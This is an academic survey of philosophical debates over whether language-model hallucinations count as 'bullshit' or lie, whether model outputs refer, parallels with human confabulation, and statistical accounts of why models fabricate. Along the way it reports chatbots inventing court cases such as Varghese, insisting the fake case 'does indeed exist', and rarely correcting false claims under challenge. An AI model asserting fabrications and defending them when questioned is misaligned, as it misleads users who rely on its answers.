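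Wyatt proposes to judge the output and ignore the process behind it. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition classifies the two cases correctly and doesn't require a view on whether models have attitudes. But calling output bullshit then only identifies it as worthless, and no longer explains why a model produces it.

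Hicks, Humphries and Slater also claim that "bullshit" predicts a chatbot's behaviour better than rival terms. They argue that access to real sources ought to help ChatGPT a great deal if it is hallucinating, but that if it is bullshitting, it will use them to sound more convincing. They cite tests in which Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics and looks up data, made ChatGPT only moderately better at simple mathematical questions. ChatGPT still often failed on questions that took several steps. They also cite evidence that a chatbot that has to defend a false claim tends to produce more falsehoods and seldom corrects itself. ChatGPT's reply that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" fits this pattern.

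These predictions fit the chatbots of 2023, but that fit is only weak evidence of indifference to truth. The model had trouble with Wolfram Alpha partly because it often failed to put a problem in a form the program could accept, and a person who cares about the truth can also phrase a question badly. A better test would use questions where the convincing answer differs from the true one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure such indifference directly with a "Bullshit Index".

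Part of the case for "bullshit" is practical. The Scientific American article warns that "hallucination" encourages people to see a mind in the program and to blame it for mistakes that are the fault of its users or makers. It isn't obvious that "bullshit" avoids this, since bullshitting is also something people do. Routledge adds that the rhetoric of bullshit harms education by getting in the way of teaching students to use chatbots more safely.

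### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

The most common objection is that indifference is an attitude. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an online commentary, says that calling a language model indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that they use "indifference" to mean only the absence of concern.

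Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, grants them this but argues that the same problem arises earlier. A bullshitter has to say something, and on the standard view saying something requires intentions. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, for example, nobody has asked for quiet. If a language model has no intentions, then it isn't a speaker and says nothing whose truth it could disregard.

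Several writers locate the indifference outside the model. In the Undark essay, Bergstrom and Ogbunu locate it in designers who set out to impress users without care for the truth. The linguist Mark Liberman suggests "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" in a Language Log post titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the same title as the Glasgow philosophers' paper. *The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in the reward function, the rule that scores a model's answers during training, and uses the phrase "bullshit without bullshitter".

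This makes the charge easier to check, because people can find out what a company rewarded. It also makes the charge depend on those rewards. A company that rewards a model only for correct answers isn't indifferent to truth in that part of training, whatever is going on inside the model.

Fisher's own solution is to remove mental states from the definition. Under the new definition, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a request for facts with a statement that could be true or false, without first assessing whether the statement is true. Plain next-token prediction meets this definition, but engineers can add a check for truth, so Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to.

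Fisher illustrates this with John Major, a former British prime minister. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time Major fell in a pond, though Fisher knew of no such incident. ChatGPT produced a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such a fall. Fisher notes that other users still got false stories from similar prompts, so the two replies may differ only because of random sampling, and not because ChatGPT had begun to check its output.

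A program can check an answer after the model has written it, by comparing the draft with online sources and removing or flagging whatever doesn't match. The check can also come before the answer, as when a chatbot passes a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, which calculates it from their coordinates. Fisher doesn't require the sources to be good or the answers to be true, since people who sincerely repeat a mistake aren't bullshitting either. A system that checked its output and released only the falsehoods wouldn't be bullshitting on this definition, but doing something closer to lying.

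Much depends on what counts as assessing a statement. Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that a model consults a database the way it does everything else, by generating a likely query and then a likely answer. This worry is reasonable for a model that merely has search results in its prompt, but it applies less to a system like Bouyamourn's Learn-Babble-Prune, in which a separate program blocks every unmatched sentence.

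It is also unclear why the assessment has to happen at the moment of answering. Someone who says from memory that Paris is the capital of France doesn't stop to check, and we don't call this bullshit, because they learned it from a decent source. If earlier checking counts for people, training on checked answers might count for language models.

*Language Without Propositions* accepts that hallucination resembles bullshit, but argues that human bullshitters understand the norm they are ignoring and could speak truthfully if they wished. On this view, a language model cannot disregard truth because it has no concept of it. The paper therefore distinguishes models from bullshitters by the same inability to care about truth that Hicks, Humphries and Slater think is enough for soft bullshit.

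This is partly a dispute about a word, but it raises the practical question of whether a model can stop bullshitting when asked to. Frankfurt quotes a poem by Ezra Pound in which a speaker demands the names of the books of the Bible and adds "don't bullshit ME". A human bullshitter could respond by sticking to what he knows. Millière observed in the Nautilus article that the right prompt could nudge GPT-3 towards accuracy too. But this doesn't show that GPT-3 had a concept of truth, because a prompt that resembles the opening of a careful text would make a careful continuation more likely even without one.

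### Aim or reference?

The two deflationary accounts differ about meaning, but they are easy to confuse because Hicks, Humphries and Slater quote Shah and Bender's remark that language models only manipulate the form of language. Hicks and his colleagues say that a chatbot's sentences are typically meaningful, citing Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that a model's words may well refer. Shah and Bender, in a footnote, attribute all the meaning to the reader.

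Frankfurt's concept fits the first of these views better. He rejects a dictionary definition that equates "bull" with nonsense, because bull can have meaning, and he assumes that bullshit refers to some state of affairs. Someone who bullshits about Avianca is still talking about Avianca. A meaningless string of words is neither true nor false, so no one can be indifferent to its truth.

Human bullshitters also complicate the missing-reference argument. Their words refer as well as anyone else's, but they still make things up. Reference is therefore not enough to prevent fabrication, which can result from indifference to truth alone.

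We can see how the two explanations differ by imagining two systems. One is a robot with cameras that link its word "dog" to actual dogs, but its makers reward it only for pleasing people. The other learns from text alone, and its makers reward it only for answers that match a reliable encyclopedia. The text-only system should fabricate more if fabrication comes mainly from a missing link to the world, while the robot should fabricate more if it comes mainly from the wrong aim.

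The accounts are compatible if we distinguish what a sentence means from what the system understands. "The capital of France is Paris" has a conventional meaning in English, and Fisher argues that it conveys that information in reply to a question even if the model didn't intend to convey it. A model might output such sentences without understanding them, as the Scientific American article suggests. Bender and Koller can accept both claims because they already separate conventional meaning from a speaker's intent. Shah and Bender's footnote is harder to reconcile with these accounts.

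Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention another option, fictionalism, in a footnote. On this view, we talk as if a chatbot's output expressed propositions, even if it is strictly meaningless. The output is then false, and bullshit, only within the pretence.

Even if a model's output can consistently be called both bullshit and lacking in reference, the missing reference may explain little. If indifference to truth explains why human bullshitters invent things, it could also explain why models do. A deflationist might answer that in a model the missing reference explains the indifference, because a system that cannot represent Avianca cannot try to get the facts about Avianca right. But a filter like Learn-Babble-Prune could keep a chatbot's statements about Avianca close to the facts even if neither the filter nor the chatbot represented the airline.

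## Do a model's words refer, and can they be false if they do not?

The missing-reference argument assumes that training on text alone leaves a model's words without any link to things. Several philosophers of language reject this assumption, because people often refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about.

### How a name gets around

On an older theory associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers connect with it. Saul Kripke attacked this theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives a version of the attack in which Martha has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she says something false about Obama, even though her only description of him, "not born in the United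 States", fits billions of other people and doesn't fit him.

On Kripke's own picture, someone first names a thing, either in its presence, as parents name a baby, or by describing it. The name then passes along a chain of speakers. Someone who hears of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him even if they can't tell him apart from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

Kripke adds the condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, their "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Most of the dispute about language models concerns this condition.

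### Text with a history

Externalists hold that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this result, not Giuseppe Peano, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

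Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the word's "natural history", the causal chain that connects a community's use of a word to the thing it refers to. They also use Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because the words had different histories.

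A model's training text has such a history too. The people who wrote its sentences about Peano were talking about him, whether or not the model has access to that fact. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that even if a model has access only to form, it does not follow that its words fail to refer. They point out that Bender and Koller's argument is slightly different, since it concerns whether a system can learn what words mean. The octopus might therefore fail to learn what "coconut" means even if the word in its messages refers to coconuts.

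Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and perhaps on whether it can implicitly intend to follow that community's usage, as a small child does. They don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. They end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human mind and can form intentions.

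In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. The reply assumes that explaining why one thing happened rather than another means citing a difference between them. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because only H₂O played a part in the word's history. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water anyone pointed at also contained oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't obviously help, since chemists also ask for "water" when they want an impure liquid, and what they count as water varies with the experiment.

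Ostertag adds that Kripke's chain was never purely causal, because each link depends on an intention. He thinks a model's words could in principle refer if the model had such intentions or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts both conditions.

The oxygen problem shows that history alone is an incomplete theory of reference. But the problem is about how "water" came to refer to H₂O, which people settled long before engineers collected any training text. A model only has to preserve that reference, so the question is whether anything except an intention can preserve it.

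### Inheritance without intentions

Koch assumes that models have no mental states but argues that the names they use can still refer. He separates learning a name from using it later. People usually utter names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that a speaker doesn't intend to depart from the usual reference. When a speaker learns a name, something has to ensure continuity with earlier uses. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in models, because engineers build them to use words as the training text uses them. He extends the argument to words such as "water" and "gold", which Kripke thought people introduce and pass on in much the same way as names.

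Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words as people do, because they learn from statistics about where words occur and can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Green prefers a simpler argument that their words have meaning, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks, and the words still have that meaning. Dust that settles into the same shape contains no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "if" and "every", which don't name anything.

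Koch replied later in 2025 in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* He explains that he never meant that models and people process language alike, only that designers build models to continue human usage. He also argues that Austin's phatic acts require intentions, since a person whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't uttered the word. He adds that grammar can't connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone he has never heard of happens to have it, he hasn't referred to that person.

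The made-up name is a strong objection to Green, but the cough is a weaker one. Koch allows training to replace the intention in Kripke's theory because training keeps usage continuous. Green could similarly say that training replaces the intention in Austin's theory, because a model's sentences, unlike a cough, don't resemble English by accident.

Koch's account also has a gap, because training normally makes a chatbot's usage continuous with earlier usage but doesn't guarantee it. If a user asks a chatbot to name a pet aardvark, it may suggest "Napoleon", which would be a new use of the name.

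### The case for intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. To defend the first claim, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports kind, which would make her sentence true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. They conclude that her intention settles what "bat" means, even against the most natural interpretation.

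They think the point applies to all words. Any string of letters could mean many things under different conventions, so something has to connect a speaker to a particular set. The speaker's intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit intentions. The program that turns text into tokens splits it into frequent strings of letters, not units of meaning, so "bat" gets the same code for the animal and the sports equipment. Networks of the same design can learn from brain scans or protein data, so nothing in the design marks the input as language. And training teaches the model only to predict tokens.

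These reasons vary in strength. The code for "bat" is the same in every context only when it enters the network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a model's representations of tokens depend on context, so "bat" can end up with one representation after "cricket" and another after "cave". This doesn't show that the model intends anything, but the network may contain the information needed to tell the two meanings apart. It also matters little that a similar network could have learned about proteins, if this one learned English.

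The demand for intentions is harder to dismiss. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a rival theory on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Suppose the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned about the name "Muhammad". When a bank's chatbot tells another Muhammad his credit score, the theory seems to imply that the chatbot is referring to the boxer. Green answers a similar worry about "Aristotle" by saying that context often settles which bearer is relevant, and that sometimes nothing does. That seems true of people's use of names too, and it makes little difference to names with one famous bearer, such as "Shakespeare".

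### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerned programs that manipulate symbols, but a language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how both these vectors and the output they lead to can be about anything without a human to interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation may be linked to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's usage, or to a body of knowledge. They argue that only the link to things in the world, which they call referential grounding, bears on the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

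They propose that some models already have referential grounding, especially those fine-tuned on human ratings. Such models, they argue, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. For example, if raters prefer "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to "Shakespeare was born in 2023", they reward the model for matching a fact about Shakespeare and not only for continuing a text plausibly. If training keeps an inner state because it helps the model match such facts, that state arguably has the function of tracking them. This would also explain how the state can be wrong, just as a stuck fuel gauge is wrong because its function is to show how much fuel is in the tank.

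Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a concept of truth. They also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object that an account like this, which depends on human ratings, can't explain why base models trained without them also write text that seems meaningful.

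### Getting Shakespeare's birthday wrong

Fabrication makes it harder to deny that a model's words refer. Luke's sentence is false because it is about Peano and misdescribes what he did, whereas the ants' trail isn't false because it isn't about anyone. If a model's output is like the trail, then its sentence "Shakespeare was born in 2023" isn't false either. Deflationists who say that a chatbot's words lack reference but that it outputs falsehoods need to explain what those falsehoods are about.

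Lederman and Mahowald explain how a model's words could refer even if the model has no mind. The words in a photocopied biography of Shakespeare refer to him even if a machine made the copy by accident, because they come from words that an author wrote. They argue that new sentences can also get their meaning in this way. Imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false. The new sentence is still meaningful because the name comes from texts about Plato and the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

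Lederman and Mahowald think language models produce text that people can understand because they learn from text that people can understand. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A model that confabulates a birth year can therefore still produce a meaningful sentence, even though the year is wrong.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to the statistics of the text. Suppose the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. Training on the same text would still produce the same model. This is true, but a photocopier would also make the same copies if the marks on the page meant something else, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. They can reply that a photocopier preserves a whole text with an author's intentions behind it, whereas a model rearranges the pieces.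 The disagreement is then about how much a text can be rearranged and still keep its meaning, and the name-swapping program suggests that it can be rearranged quite a lot.

### A case that no court decided

The sentence "A federal appeals court decided *Varghese*" raises a different problem, because there is no such case. The same problem arises in human speech. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and astronomers called it Vulcan. The planet didn't exist, but people who said that Vulcan orbits the Sun weren't talking nonsense.

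Philosophers have several theories of such empty names. Russell held that an ordinary name abbreviates a description. The sentence about *Varghese* then means that exactly one case fits a certain description and that an appeals court decided it, which is false. Frege thought that a sentence with an empty name can express a thought but is neither true nor false. Mark Sainsbury holds that a name's meaning is a condition something must meet to be its bearer, and that simple sentences containing the name are false if nothing meets it. On another view, a made-up name refers to a made-up thing, as "Sherlock Holmes" may refer to a character that Conan Doyle created. *Varghese* would then refer to an invented case, and the sentence would be false because courts don't decide invented cases.

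A sentence can therefore be false even if a name in it doesn't refer. Judge Castel's finding that *Varghese* doesn't exist is true and meaningful, although the name has no bearer. A false sentence does need meaning, but on most of these theories an empty name can contribute to that. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, discusses another fabricated citation, *Matter of Bourguignon*, under the heading of purported reference without an object.

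The table shows what each account of models seems to imply for the two examples.

| Account | "Shakespeare was born in 2023" | "A federal appeals court decided *Varghese*" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | False of the poet, if the model belongs to a speech community | No history leads back to a case, so the name is empty |
| Koch | False of the poet, because training preserves reference | Empty, even if a real case happened to have the same name |
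| Green | False, because the words have their usual meanings | Grammatical English, but the case name has no usual bearer |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | False, if training has tied the model's states to the poet | There is no case for any state to keep track of |
| Lederman and Mahowald | False, with a meaning that comes from the training text | The ordinary words have meaning, but the case name has none to inherit |
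| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless, and false only on its most natural interpretation | The same |

Case names complicate this a little because they are partly descriptive. "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*" suggests a dispute between someone called Varghese and a real airline, so a real case with those parties would have some claim to be its referent, whatever we think of "Buguhajorishka". But descriptions can also mislead, since the docket number and page reference that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* lead to two other real cases, and nobody would conclude that *Varghese* refers to either.

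On the causal theory, whether ChatGPT's *Zicherman* citation names an invented case or gives false details about a real one depends on where the name came from. If the model produced "*Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*" because its training text discussed the real 1996 case, the citation is about that case and gets the court and year wrong. If the model put the name together from unrelated pieces, the citation is about nothing, and the match is a coincidence. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the name in the output doesn't refer either way, so there is no fact about which of these the citation does.

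### Names that a model coins

Unlike *Varghese*, the new names that Lederman and Mahowald discuss are for things that exist. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person and tell true facts about that person under an unrelated, made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if no training text uses it for him. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

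If a model has no intentions, its words might get their reference from someone else's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates. Human raters can't be essential, because Lederman and Mahowald expect base models to manage the task too. The designers' intentions don't seem to be enough either. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. The user's intentions aren't necessary, since a random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance. They consider the reader the most promising candidate.

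They also consider attributing intentions to the model itself. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. This doesn't require consciousness. Suppose a model says without evidence that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing this belief to the model can still be useful if it predicts that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. ChatGPT's behaviour over *Varghese* was similar, since it supplied the text of the decision and then insisted that the case was real. An interpretationist would have much less reason to attribute a belief to a model that named a different case in every run.

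People usually produce an empty name by trying to name something and failing, as Le Verrier did with the planet Vulcan. A system that can't try to name anything can't fail in this way, so a deflationist who denies that models have intentions can't explain the invented decision *Varghese* in the same way. The deflationist could still say that the output describes a decision by a certain court, on a certain page of a certain volume, and that no such decision exists. But this assumes that "court", "page" and "decision" have their ordinary meanings in the model's output.

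### False only for the reader?

A deflationist can avoid that assumption by saying that the output is false only as its reader interprets it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold this view. They describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and say that readers give the output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Shah and Bender's footnote, in which readers supply all the meaning, suggests a similar view. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, compares such views to Daniel Webster's interpretation of the Old Man of the Mountain, a face-shaped rock formation, as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity. Wheeler rejects them and argues that the output gets its meaning and truth-value from the system's designers, who built it to produce true sentences.

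Although it has drawbacks, the reader-based view is consistent and fits *Mata v. Avianca* quite well. The lawyers meant something when they cited *Varghese*, so their filing contained a false statement even if ChatGPT's text did not.

If a model's words do not refer, the missing-reference argument cannot show that the model literally produces falsehoods. The model produces strings that become false claims only when readers interpret them, and its correct answers are true only in the same way. Some deflationists may accept this, but it changes what they are claiming when they say that chatbots make things up.

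The view also has to specify whose interpretation counts. If any reader's will do, "A bat is a mammal" is false for someone who takes "bat" to mean sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this result by appealing to the most natural interpretation, which readers choose partly because it is likely to teach them something. But that standard doesn't depend on any particular reader. A program could compare a citation with court records and correctly flag it as false before anyone had read it. It is then hard to distinguish the claim that the output is false on its most natural interpretation from the claim that its words have their conventional meanings.

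True output poses the largest problem for deflationary accounts. People often learn things by pretending that a chatbot's text has meaning, but not by pretending the same of marks made by the wind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that they leave open how people can gain knowledge from text that isn't anyone's testimony. The obvious answer is that the facts influenced what people wrote in the training data, which in turn shaped the model's text. Deflationists who give this answer accept a causal chain from Shakespeare to the model's use of "Shakespeare". They can still deny that the chain amounts to reference without an intention behind it, but they can no longer say that the model's words have no connection to the world.

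## Does fabrication follow from a lack of reference?

Even if the deflationists are right that no word in a chatbot's output refers to anything, they still have to show that this explains its false statements. Whether it does depends on whether a system without reference is bound to fabricate, and on whether a system with reference could fabricate just as much.

### True answers lack it too

If a model's words don't refer, they don't refer in its correct answers either. Missing reference therefore can't explain why only some answers are false, and neither can the lack of direct access to the world that Floridi and colleagues describe.

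A deflationist could reply that missing reference explains why models fabricate at all, though not which answers they get wrong. But this works only if systems without reference generally fabricate, and some don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes several that never would. One prints a document picked at random from an error-free collection. Another answers "I don't know" to everything. A more useful one combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. Nobody thinks the database understands what gold is, but the system can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything else.

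These systems are much more limited than a chatbot, which writes new sentences, and a deflationist can reasonably restrict the argument to systems that do that. Bouyamourn's second theorem implies that new sentences can be false even when a system builds them from true ones. But then the writing of new sentences explains much of the fabrication, and the deflationist has to show that a system whose words refer would write them more accurately.

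### People who confabulate

Some people confabulate severely even though their words refer. German neurologists first used the term "confabulation" in the early 1900s for the false memory reports of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Hirstein's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 collection on confabulation, gives the example of a former office worker who says he spent yesterday doing the year-end inventory, although he retired 20 years ago.

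*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes CA, a 67-year-old patient with the syndrome. When a doctor asked how her illness began, she said that her throat was so sore that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist who, after a ruptured aneurysm, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she had to see patients at the clinic that was treating her.

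CA's word "mother" refers to her mother, and the psychiatrist was mistaken about a real clinic. So confabulation, like human bullshit, doesn't require a lack of reference. This doesn't prove that missing reference plays no part in language models' fabrications, since one symptom can have several causes.

The clinical cases also suggest another explanation for fabrication. Hirstein proposes that confabulation requires two failures. First, a memory or perceptual system breaks down, so the person lacks some information. Then the brain's executive processes, which normally check memories and perceptions, fail to reject the false answer that replaces it. People with only the first kind of damage usually admit they can't remember.

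Some of the best evidence that a gap in memory, however large, isn't enough to cause confabulation comes from patients who have lost the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients with complete damage to it on both sides have severe amnesia but don't confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, links confabulation to an area at the front of the brain and to a failure to monitor memories.

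Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, show the same pattern outside memory. If a patient closes their eyes and an experimenter puts a key in their left hand, only the right hemisphere gets the information, and it can't speak. Hirstein reports that the left hemisphere confidently names something plausible, such as a pen or a lighter, rather than admitting ignorance. The patient gives this wrong answer despite knowing what pens and lighters are.

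Researchers still disagree about what causes confabulation. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several explanations, including failed monitoring, a disturbed sense of time, and a wish to fill gaps to avoid embarrassment. Dalla Barba and La Corte favour a disturbed sense of personal time. They think the hippocampus generates the confabulations, which would explain why patients without a hippocampus don't confabulate. Metapsychology's review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* objects that some confabulations don't involve both of the failures he describes.

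According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, most confabulations are plausible, and the most common kind presents a habit or a repeated event as something that happened on a particular occasion. Bizarre stories made up less than 5% of confabulations in the studies they cite. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend, and the radiologist suspected nothing. This is a little like what a language model does when it fills a gap with whatever usually appears there, though the model draws its patterns from other people's text, while a patient's habits are their own.

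If Hirstein is roughly right, lacking a fact and failing to notice the gap are separate problems, and only people with both confabulate. The same could hold for a model. One that had never encountered a case on bankruptcy and the Montreal Convention could still output "I know of no such case" if something in the system registered the gap. Hirstein also suggests that people may have several monitoring abilities, each covering some of their thoughts, rather than a single general one. If models are similar, a developer who trained a model to detect when it couldn't do a sum might find that it still invented citations.

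### Two senses of "ungrounded"

Hirstein defines confabulation by six conditions. A person confabulates if she claims something, believes it, and is confident of it, but her thought is ill-grounded, and she doesn't know this but should. "Ill-grounded" here has to do with evidence, so a Korsakoff's patient who correctly says it is Tuesday after four wrong answers may still be confabulating, because he had no good basis for his answer.

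Discussions of language models often use "ungrounded" for a lack of either semantic or epistemic grounding. The missing-reference argument is tempting partly because it is easy to slide between the two:

1. A model's statements are ungrounded.
2. Ungrounded statements are guesses.
3. So a model's statements are guesses.

If the premises are read in the semantic sense, deflationists accept the first, but the second is false, since a clerk who copies a record without being able to read it isn't guessing. If they are read in the epistemic sense, the second is plausible, but the first needs its own argument. It also looks wrong for "The capital of France is Paris", which the training text repeatedly supports.

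*Language Without Propositions* summarizes the prevailing view as holding that a model's outputs "remain epistemically suspended" without external grounding. This view groups contact with facts, perception and causal interaction with the world together as grounding, but they are different things. For example, someone can have a causal connection to a person without any evidence about their birthday.

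A deflationist can repair the argument by explaining how a lack of reference leads to a lack of evidence:

1. A model has no link to the world.
2. So it can't compare its output with the world.
3. So nothing checks its output.
4. So when its training text doesn't settle a question, it outputs an unchecked guess, which is often false.

This version is much better. It fits Hirstein's idea that confabulation needs a failure of checking as well as a gap, and it explains why a model is usually right about Paris. Its weakest step is from the second claim to the third, because people often check statements against other texts, without looking at the things the statements are about. A historian compares one document with another, and anyone can find out that *Varghese* doesn't exist by searching a database of court decisions.

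A model can check its answers against each other. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results. The rates of wrong answers are calculated from two scores in the paper, so rounding may put them off by a point.

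| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two thirds of the other models', without any new contact with the world. A deflationist can fairly criticize this check for missing many errors, since a model that makes the same mistake twice passes it. But the repaired argument now depends on how good such checks can get, which we can't work out from the absence of reference alone.

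### Generating and judging

Kalai and his colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, explain fabrication without mentioning reference. They argue in their 2025 paper that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, because a system that reliably produces valid statements must in effect have rejected the invalid alternatives. So if no one could tell valid statements from errors using the available data, a model that learned from those data will produce errors.

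To make this precise, they divide a finite set of plausible strings into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes their result stronger, since real text contains many. They then imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which the task is to label each item as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random.

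Any language model can take this test. We look up the probability that the model gives to a string and label the string valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this method mislabels, and err for the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

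The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and how often the source of the training text produces those strings.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mislabelling. If the method labels an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test includes it. If the method rejects valid strings that make up a share m of real text, those strings account for m/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives the strings below the threshold a total probability of at least m. The valid strings among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of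 at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

The result matters more because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the strings above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training penalty, so training wouldn't yet have reached a minimum. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards.

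The proof does not depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, producing text word by word is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. If they are right, the pressure to fabricate comes from fitting the distribution of text.

### A birthday that isn't in the training text

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

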